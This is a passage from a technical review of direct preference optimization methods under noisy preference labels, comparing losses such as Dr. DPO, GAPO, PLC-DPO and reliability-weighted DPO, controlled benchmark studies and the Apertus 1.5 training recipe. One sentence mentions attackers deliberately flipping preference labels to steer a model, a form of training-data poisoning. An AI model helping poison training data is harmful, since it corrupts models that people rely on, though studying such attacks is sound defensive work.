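That study is *Learning Where It Matters*, which introduces Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO). GAPO measures how fragile each pair's margin is. It scores responses as SimPO does, without a reference model. For each batch, it moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the batch's average margin fastest, and records how far each pair's margin falls. If Γ is this fall, the pair's weight in the real update is

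β · σ(γ − β · Γ),

where γ is a constant. Pairs whose margins fall furthest count least.

The table gives held-out accuracy for Pythia 2.8B trained on Anthropic HH. The length-dependent flips create a bias towards shorter responses.

| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
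| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

When labels are flipped at random, GAPO leads at every flip rate, but it also leads with no flips. As the flip rate rises from 0% to 40%, GAPO loses 7.0 points and Dr. DPO 7.4, while plain DPO loses the least, at 6.3. GAPO never leads Dr. DPO by more than one point, and each result comes from a single run. All five of Dr. DPO's figures for random flips match those Wu and colleagues published in 2024, so *Learning Where It Matters* probably copied them instead of rerunning the method.

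A second test used Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback with 20% of the labels flipped at random. GAPO's length-controlled win rate was 27.8%, Dr. DPO's 27.4% and SimPO's 25.1%. On the original labels, GAPO scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%, so the flips lowered GAPO's win rate slightly more than SimPO's.

GAPO is not good at finding flipped pairs. With 20% of labels flipped, flipped pairs made up 30% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, so most of the pairs GAPO down-weighted most had correct labels. By the end of the first epoch, a flipped pair's weight was on average 17% lower than a clean pair's, which left flipped pairs with about 17% of the total weight. Under DPO, they would have 65% once clean pairs reached a margin of 2. GAPO's weights depend on how easily the margin falls, not on its current size, so they don't systematically favor pairs that contradict the model. GAPO's robustness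 may come more from this than from detecting errors.

### Why a shared error can defeat a robust loss

When 40% of labels are flipped based on length, Dr. DPO's accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model has learned something systematically wrong.

Suppose the longer response is better in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one is better in 40. Swapping the labels of 40 of those 60 leaves 80 pairs in which the shorter response is marked as better. The rule "prefer the shorter response" then agrees with 80% of the labels, while the true preferences agree with only 60% of them. The 20 pairs that contradict the rule are all labeled correctly, but a model that learns the rule will treat them as errors.

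DPO gives the most weight to pairs that contradict what the model has learned. If the model has learned the rule with a margin of 2, the 20 correct pairs that contradict it have a total weight of 20 × 0.881 = 17.6 and the other 80 have 80 × 0.119 = 9.5, so training weakens the rule. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 gives every pair a weight of 0.105 at these margins (before dividing by the batch average). The totals are then 2.1 and 8.4, so training strengthens the rule. A model that followed the rule completely would get 40% of the clean held-out pairs right, not far from Dr. DPO's 44.9%.

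Random flips create no competing rule. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* gives a formula that covers both cases. Let η be the share of people who prefer response A to response B. Labels that favor A flip with probability ε₀, and labels that favor B flip with probability ε₁. The share of recorded labels that favor A is then

q = (1 − ε₀) · η + ε₁ · (1 − η),

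and DPO's best margin is log(q / (1 − q)). For η = 80%, this is 1.39 with clean labels. Random flips at a rate of 40% reduce q to 56% and the margin to 0.24, which still has the right sign. If A is the longer response and the flips follow the example above, ε₀ is two thirds and ε₁ is zero. Then q is 27% and the best margin is −1.0.

No loss can correct this bias from the labels alone, because a real 73% preference for B would produce the same data. Correcting it requires outside information, such as a second set of labels without the same bias.

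### How many flips can a method find?

Even random flips are hard to identify individually. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated the limit for a single label per pair. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, and the true margin d is known, the best possible test still errs with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|d|)).

The share of people who prefer the other response is 27% at a margin of 1 and 12% at a margin of 2, so an unexpected label may come from one of them rather than from a flip. Finding every flip among n pairs requires margins of at least about log n. For 20,000 pairs that is 9.9, a margin at which only one person in 20,000 would disagree. If a fixed share of the pairs have smaller margins, the chance of finding every flip goes to zero as the dataset grows.

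Their own method, reliability-weighted DPO, gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of its label as

w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m),

where m is the margin. At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at w = ½ the pair has no effect, and at w = 0 training reverses the label. For a pair at a margin of −2, lowering w from 1 to 0.7 reduces the weight of the update from 0.88 to 0.12. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the reliabilities. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts the label clearly enough.

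Luo and colleagues prove that this procedure can find the clear-cut flips even if a fixed share of all labels is wrong. The proof assumes a linear scoring model, labels that are either fully reliable or fully reversed, and preferences that become sharper as the dataset grows. It also requires the first DPO fit to point in roughly the right direction. Random flips generally allow this, but flips tied to a feature such as length can push the first fit towards the wrong rule, and the method then keeps that rule. The guarantee does not cover the settings they used for their language model.

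In simulations with 10% to 40% random flips, reliability-weighted DPO reduced the relative error of the estimated preference weights from 0.63 to 0.38, the lowest of the methods compared. However, the angle between the estimated and true weights fell only from 21.9 to 21.7 degrees, compared with 8.6 degrees for a fit to the correct labels. This angle determines which response a linear model prefers, so most of the improvement was in how strongly the model preferred it. The method did much better when only clear-cut pairs were flipped, flagging 95% of those flips and fewer than 1% of the correct pairs.

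Flipped labels were harder to detect with a language model. The method flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others. It lowered the weights of the flagged pairs but never reversed their labels.

*PLC-DPO* (posterior label correction; Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reverses labels by dividing each pair's weight between three states: clean, flipped and tied. The clean state uses the ordinary DPO loss, the flipped state uses the loss with the labels swapped, and the tied state pushes the margin towards zero. To set these weights, the method standardises the margin by subtracting a moving average and dividing by a moving standard deviation. If z is the result, the scores for the three states are z/0.55, −z/0.55 and −|z|/1.15, plus fixed starting values, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Training begins with plain DPO and then mixes in the corrected loss, most strongly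 for pairs where one state dominates. The method requires no extra passes through the model.

Subtracting the average margin can give the flipped state the most weight even when the policy agrees with the label. For example, if margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and the three states have equal starting values, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −0.5, which gives the flipped state a weight of 70%. Reliability-weighted DPO avoids this by rescaling the margins without centering them.

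PLC-DPO finds flipped labels inconsistently. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, it separated the pairs usefully, giving the flipped state an average weight of 0.47 on swapped pairs and 0.20 on the others. In another test, which swapped the labels of hard pairs, the result depended on the flip rate. At 30%, the weights were 0.55 on swapped pairs and 0.43 on the rest. At 5%, they were 0.07 and 0.28, so the method rated correct labels as more likely to be flipped than wrong ones. Luo and colleagues found that its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, but they examined only the finished model and would have missed accurate corrections made earlier in training.

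### Whether the trained models write better answers

Luo and colleagues also provide the most informative comparison of win rates, because they repeat every run with three random seeds and include another group's method at its published settings. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs. A reward model compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO policy trained on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the flipped labels did no net harm.

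| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO and robust DPO did better, as the analysis of their losses predicts. Both received the true flip rate. The two newer methods did not get worse as the flip rate rose, and the difference between those two is smaller than the variation between seeds.

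Both also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so scoring above 50% is not evidence that they correct noise. PLC-DPO's steadiness is hard to explain if its corrections were targeted no better than chance. Restraining the margins in general can't fully explain it, because conservative DPO also restrains them and came last.

Cho and colleagues tested their own method, PLC-DPO, with 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped. PLC-DPO's win rates against DPO trained on clean labels were 67%, 66%, 71% and 62%. ROPO came second with 56%, 55%, 65% and 57%, and Dr. DPO fell from 51% to 34%. The test used only 80 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of over five points. On two other datasets, with a larger model and more prompts, ROPO and PLC-DPO were within about three points of each other at the 20% and 30% flip rates.

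Meta-reweighted DPO trains a small network to weight each preference pair, instead of using a fixed formula. The network takes the difference and the sum of the pair's two implicit rewards as input. To train it without clean labels, the method makes a trial update to the policy, then checks whether the policy still prefers the same response when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back into English. The network learns to give weights that make the policy's preferences agree across the two versions of the prompt, based only on pairs where the policy is at least 60% confident.

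The test used Llama-2-7B, 800 prompts per task and GPT-5.1 as the judge. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the same flipped labels, counting ties as half a win.

| Method | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 39.1 | 37.8 | 42.6 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 45.4 |
| Robust DPO | 66.4 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 62.6 | 66.3 | 61.1 |
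| Dr. DPO | 72.2 | 75.9 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Fixed weight σ(m) | 72.1 | 76.5 | 68.3 | 72.5 | 74.7 | 60.0 |
| Meta-reweighted DPO | 73.8 | 76.3 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 80.4 | 62.0 |

The fixed-weight ablation multiplies each pair's loss by σ(m). Apart from a rescaling of each batch, this is nearly the same as Dr. DPO with β′ = 1, yet the two differ by up to 2.7 points. Differences of that size between other methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better. Meta-reweighted DPO clearly beats Dr. DPO in two of the six columns, TL;DR at 40% and HH at 30%, and performs about the same in the other four.

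On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, the network gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On Anthropic HH with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network could hardly distinguish them.

### How far such tests can be trusted

Much real label noise consists of near-ties and disagreement rather than swapped labels on clear-cut pairs. Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO on ambiguous data by replacing up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally rated responses. Its win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58% to 69%. But when they applied a model trained on the original data to these pairs, the tied state had an average weight of only 0.09 on the added ties and 0.08 on the other pairs. On a dataset with several human labels per pair, the average weight was 0.08 when everyone agreed and 0.10 when most people called the pair a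 tie. PLC-DPO may help with ambiguous data, but apparently not by recognising which pairs are ambiguous.

A defence against random noise does not necessarily protect against deliberate errors. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who flips selected labels to steer the model towards a chosen policy.

Results also depend on how success is measured. The GAPO noise table contains only held-out accuracy, which can diverge from win rates. Luo and colleagues report that accuracy on clean pairs fell slightly for both PLC-DPO and their own method, although win rates held up. Win rates depend on the opponent. A method compared against DPO trained on the same flipped labels can appear to improve with more noise because DPO gets worse.

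In all four comparisons, researchers tested their own method against others, and they rarely tuned the methods equally. For meta-reweighted DPO, a 60% confidence threshold looked best when thresholds were compared on the same results the paper reports. A 70% threshold would have put the method five points behind Dr. DPO on TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, although its two clear leads hold at every threshold tested. Luo and colleagues chose one setting of their method using a validation set with 20% of labels flipped, but ran PLC-DPO at its default settings. Cho and colleagues compare their method with "rDPO", which usually means robust DPO, but they cite a paper about length correction for it, so it is unclear which method they ran.

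Dr. DPO's advantage over DPO can depend heavily on whether its β′ setting is tuned to β. In the meta-reweighting study, which used β = 0.1, Dr. DPO won 68% to 76% of TL;DR comparisons against DPO trained on the same flipped labels. In Cho and colleagues' tests at 20% and 30% flips, which used β = 0.01, it won only 51% to 54%. With the usual β′ = 1, Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's weight by an extra factor σ(m), where m is the pair's margin, and margins shrink with β. At β = 0.1, log-ratio gaps of +20 and −20 give margins of +2 and −2, and factors of 0.88 and 0.12. At β = 0.01, the same gaps give factors of 0.55 and 0.45, so the method is almost plain DPO. A smaller β′ might have restored the difference between the factors. PLC-DPO and reliability-weighted DPO rescale their margins automatically, which gives them an advantage over any rival left at a default meant for a different β.

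## Do the gains survive controlled comparisons?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers who proposed a method also chose the settings for the methods they compared it with. Two studies from 2026 proposed no new loss and each trained many methods on the same models and data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives at their default settings. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods and tuned each one. Both found few reliable gains over plain DPO.

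### Twenty methods on school mathematics

Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on pairs of its own answers to GSM8K's training problems. Li ran each method five times with different random seeds, which should change the order of the training data. The score is the share of the 1,319 test problems that the model solves.

With 19 comparisons, some method will probably beat DPO by luck. If all the methods were equally good and the tests independent, there would be a 62% chance of at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if two methods are equal. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0026.

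The table shows the methods most relevant here. ORPO uses no reference model and adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response.

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Robust DPO | 50.9% | 2.1 | +1.1 | 0.44 |
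| Conservative DPO | 50.7% | 1.9 | +1.0 | 0.49 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | 4.3 | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, and it performs worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point and that plain DPO is good enough.

The data don't support such a strong conclusion. With five runs each, a method that varies as much as DPO would need a lead of about six points to pass the corrected threshold. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but one point is less than half of DPO's standard deviation. The study therefore suggests that very large gains are unlikely, but it doesn't rule out gains of three or four points. IPO also led DPO in another of Li's experiments, which had three runs per method. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and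 every IPO run beat every DPO run.

ORPO and DPOP, the two best methods in the table, both keep the chosen response likely. In the three-run experiment, supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions also beat DPO, scoring 54.4%. Imitating good answers seems to help on this task, which could explain why ORPO and DPOP lead, if those leads are real.

### Did every method get a fair test?

The runs may not have been independent. Li found that the data-shuffling software ignored the seed, so runs with different seeds were identical. Three DPO runs, for example, all scored exactly 51.18%. Li repeated the smaller comparison with working seeds. But in the comparison of 20 methods, 12 methods each had exactly the same final loss in all five of their runs, which Li attributes to the same fault.

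Every method's scores varied across the five runs, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points, even though identical training should produce identical models. Those models should also get identical scores, because they always pick the most likely next token at test time. Li does not explain the variation. If the training runs were identical, the variation came from the evaluation, and the five runs are equivalent to a single training run. The p-values would then not reflect how much a method varies from one training run to the next.

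β-DPO's result also depends on details that the paper omits. Li reports that its training was extremely unstable but describes the method only as an adaptive schedule for β, without giving a lower limit or the number of pairs in each average. The hardware processed one pair at a time and combined eight for each update. If the code set β separately each time, it ran the per-pair version that had already failed in the tests by β-DPO's inventors.

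Averaging over all eight pairs would make negative values of β rarer, but they could still occur without a lower limit. The result is therefore better evidence of a problem with small batches than of how β-DPO performs with larger ones. An erratic loss also did not always mean a poor model. The loss of another method, SPPO, rose to 84, but its models solved 52.6% of the problems.

Li did not tune the methods, which probably hurt SimPO. Li lists β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5 for it. With these settings, the chosen response meets the target only if its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected response's, a factor of 148 per token. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite a recommended ratio of 0.5 between target and β, whereas Li's ratio is 5. In their own mathematics experiments, SimPO worked best with β = 20. The only significant result in Li's comparison may therefore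 be due to poor settings rather than a flaw in SimPO's loss.

GSM8K is also a poor test of robustness to noise. Its problems have known answers, so an automatic check can label pairs with few mistakes. Li doesn't describe the labelling, but if the labels came from such a check, conservative and robust DPO had almost no wrong labels to correct. Their scores would then show only that the corrections did no harm on clean data. It is also unclear which robust loss Li tested, because the paper labels it with an abbreviation of "distributionally robust", which fits Dr. DPO better than robust DPO.

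The runs may have been too short to reveal much drift. Each run made three passes of 400 small batches. If each small batch held one pair, as the hardware settings suggest, a run had only 150 updates.

### Does the ranking change with model size?

Li also compared five training methods at four model sizes. The table includes KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. In the first four columns, an answer counts only if it has the required format. The last column uses a more lenient rule.

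| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller model sizes and first at seven billion parameters. Li trained the largest model differently, updating only a small set of added weights, but training the three-billion-parameter model the same way hardly changed its results. Li therefore attributes the reversal to scale and recommends SimPO for models with seven billion parameters or more.

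However, much of the reversal comes from answer format. The untrained three-billion-parameter model solved 62.9% of the problems under the lenient rule and only 10.7% under the strict one. At seven billion parameters, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth of five under the lenient rule. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with tuned settings and different math data. It scored 83.0% on GSM8K with DPO and 78.9% with SimPO. The recommendation to switch to SimPO therefore has little support.

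The differences on GSM8K also did not carry over to MATH, which contains harder competition problems. Li tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on it, including one trained with online reinforcement learning. Their scores ranged from 38.7% to 58.0% on GSM8K, but all were between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH. With 5,000 problems, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the test does not distinguish the methods. A method's lead on GSM8K may therefore reflect habits such as answer format more than better reasoning.

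### Eight methods with tuned settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method the same fine-tuned starting model and the same UltraFeedback pairs. For each method, they tried at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates, then compared the best results.

They mainly distinguish pairwise losses from pointwise ones. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each response. Cal-DPO, for example, pulls the chosen response's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the rejected one's towards −1/(2β). The first three columns of results below are for Llama models, and the last is a Qwen2.5 model's average score on six mathematics tests.

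| Method | Type | 3B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 8B, Arena-Hard | 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
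| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

At eight billion parameters, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. None of the other 69 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four gives a larger difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The same pattern appeared with Mistral-7B. At three billion parameters, the difference on AlpacaEval 2 was only half a point. On summaries of Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, so the task was too easy to separate them.

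The differences within the pairwise group are small. The four length-controlled win rates for the 8B model lie within 1.5 points of each other, each with a standard error of about 0.8. ORPO's narrow lead also depends on one good configuration. Its three best configurations average 25.7%, the lowest figure in the group.

It is surprising that the pairwise losses lead, because they allow likelihood displacement, whereas a pointwise loss directly rewards a higher score for the chosen response. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that pointwise methods waste some of the model's capacity on shifting the average score for a prompt, which doesn't affect which response ranks higher.

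They tested this explanation with tiny networks of one to eight hidden units. When the scores for some prompts had an artificial bias, pointwise losses did worse than pairwise losses in networks of intermediate size. Without the bias, all the losses did equally well. This fits the results for language models, but it doesn't show that pairwise losses are safer. Comparing only the best configuration of each method leaves out the failed runs, which may matter more to a developer who can do only a few runs.

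### What tuning changes

The best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 for the 8B Llama model to 0.1 for mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. The usual default of 0.1 was best in only one of six set-ups. If researchers tune a new method but run DPO at the default β, the gain they report may therefore have little to do with the new loss.

ASFT's original loss has no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, which raised the length-controlled win rate of the eight-billion-parameter model by 8.3 points, more than the average difference between pairwise and pointwise methods.

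They also tested whether ORPO benefits from its likelihood term. After fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the chosen responses, they trained it with ORPO's preference term alone and got a length-controlled win rate of 24.1%, compared with 13.4% when they included the likelihood term and 23.4% with DPO. The model had already learned to imitate the same responses, and the likelihood term had at least as much weight as the preference term. The result supports the earlier suspicion that a strong likelihood term can turn preference training into little more than further fine-tuning.

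The forward-KL version of f-DPO scored lower than DPO on the mathematics tests, even with its own search over β. It averaged 26.7% at seven billion parameters and 28.4% at fourteen billion, while DPO averaged 30.2% and 32.8%. Poor settings therefore probably don't fully explain the forward-KL version's earlier low accuracy on Anthropic HH.

Gorbatovski and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for their chat results. Their mathematics results use four seeds, but these appear to change only how the trained model samples its answers. Small differences between methods could therefore still come from chance variation in training. The study also doesn't test β-DPO, T-REG, or any of the losses that correct for wrong labels.

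### A ranking that changes with the starting model

In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues trained four models with nine methods and measured the average score on six tests of instruction following, knowledge and reasoning. Their design is weaker because they report no repeated runs or error bars, but their results show how much the starting model matters.

ORPO did best on Mistral-7B-Base, with 31.6% against 26.8% for DPO, but more than half of this lead came from a single test, IFEval. On Llama-3-8B-Base, the older method SLiC-HF beat ORPO, 35.1% to 34.5%, although the survey's text names ORPO as the best on both base models. On the two instruction-tuned models, ORPO was last or tied for last. Only one of the 18 results for those models beat the starting model, by 0.1 points.

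These tests are not designed to measure human preferences, so a model could improve in conversation without scoring higher on them. Still, the results give little reason to expect any of the nine losses to improve general abilities in a model that already follows instructions.

### What the Apertus team chose

Apertus 1.5 is a family of openly documented models from Swiss public institutions, with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments behind its preference training in their technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*. They chose between standard and length-normalised DPO, and between stored and newly generated pairs. Their recipe uses neither a noise-correcting loss nor a changing β.

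The comparison began with 60 runs of standard DPO on an older eight-billion-parameter Apertus model, one for each combination of four learning rates, five values of β and three batch sizes. The ten best runs had average scores across 16 benchmarks within half a point of each other. Nine of them used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶, and all had a β between 0.01 and 0.1. Batch size made little difference, as all three sizes appeared among the ten.

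The team then tried length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. The best β rose to 25, which is equivalent to an ordinary β of 0.1 for a response of 250 tokens and 0.5 for a response of 50 tokens. The table compares some of the runs. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and a Llama model judged the AlpacaEval responses.

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Average gain | AlpacaEval | IFEval | BBH |
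|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | – | 5.1 | 60.1 | 54.1 |
| Standard | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | +4.1 | 37.7 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | +3.9 | 44.4 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
| Length-normalised | 25 | 10⁻⁶ | +5.5 | 30.2 | 64.1 | 53.6 |
| Length-normalised | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | +2.5 | 44.1 | 58.4 | 32.5 |
| Length-normalised | 100 | 10⁻⁶ | +3.2 | 11.7 | 63.4 | 55.4 |

Length normalisation raised the best average gain by 1.4 points but lowered the AlpacaEval score. The fifth row shows the danger of tuning on a win rate alone. The model has almost the highest AlpacaEval score in the table but lost 22 points on BBH, so reporting only AlpacaEval would have made this run look like a success.

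β and the learning rate also had to fit together. With length-normalised DPO and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only β = 25 improved on the starting model among the four values in the first search. At half that learning rate, β = 5 also worked.

### New responses and larger models

The team also tested online DPO, which generates new responses during training. For each prompt, the eight-billion-parameter model generates 12 answers, a judge model scores them, and the best and worst become the training pair. The table compares online DPO with training on stored pairs, using an intermediate version of the model. The second column shows results on benchmarks that the team didn't use during development.

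| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Stored pairs (offline) | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| New pairs (online) | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Both mixed in each step | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Combining stored and new pairs worked best here. But on the final versions of the model, online DPO alone matched the mixture, so the team chose it as the simpler method. The learning rate for online DPO mattered about as much as the source of the pairs. In an earlier test, the best rate gave an average of 56.1, while the other two gave about 55, below the 55.4 of offline DPO. Because of a software error, the responses in that test came from the starting model rather than the current policy. The team later fixed the error but kept the learning rate.

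The best online settings for the small model did not transfer to an older 70-billion-parameter Apertus. The average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens, the coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3, and the mathematics score fell from 27.2 to 20.7. The overall average score still rose from 46.3 to 47.6, so it alone would not have shown these declines. A lower learning rate and a β of 0.25 avoided them and raised the average to 49.1.

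For the final 70-billion-parameter model, the team ran offline DPO and then online DPO. Offline DPO gave the highest average score and doubled the average response length from 253 to 501 tokens, reversing a shortening that came from reinforcement learning. But 10.6% of the model's outputs remained degenerate after offline DPO, compared with 2.2% after online DPO alone and 3.3% after both stages.

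According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 added a likelihood term to DPO to stabilise training and keep the chosen responses likely. The Apertus recipe lists no such term.

The Apertus team dealt with doubtful labels when it built the pairs. For the offline data, 24 models answered each prompt, and a large Qwen model scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became the chosen and rejected responses. In 97.9% of the resulting pairs, the scores differed by at least two points, so random scoring errors should rarely have reversed a label.

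A bias in the judge could still affect many pairs. The Qwen judge also generated 21.6% of the chosen responses, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favored its own answers. One small 1.7-billion-parameter model generated 37.5% of the rejected responses, so DPO could lower its loss partly by learning to avoid that model's style, even where style was unrelated to quality.
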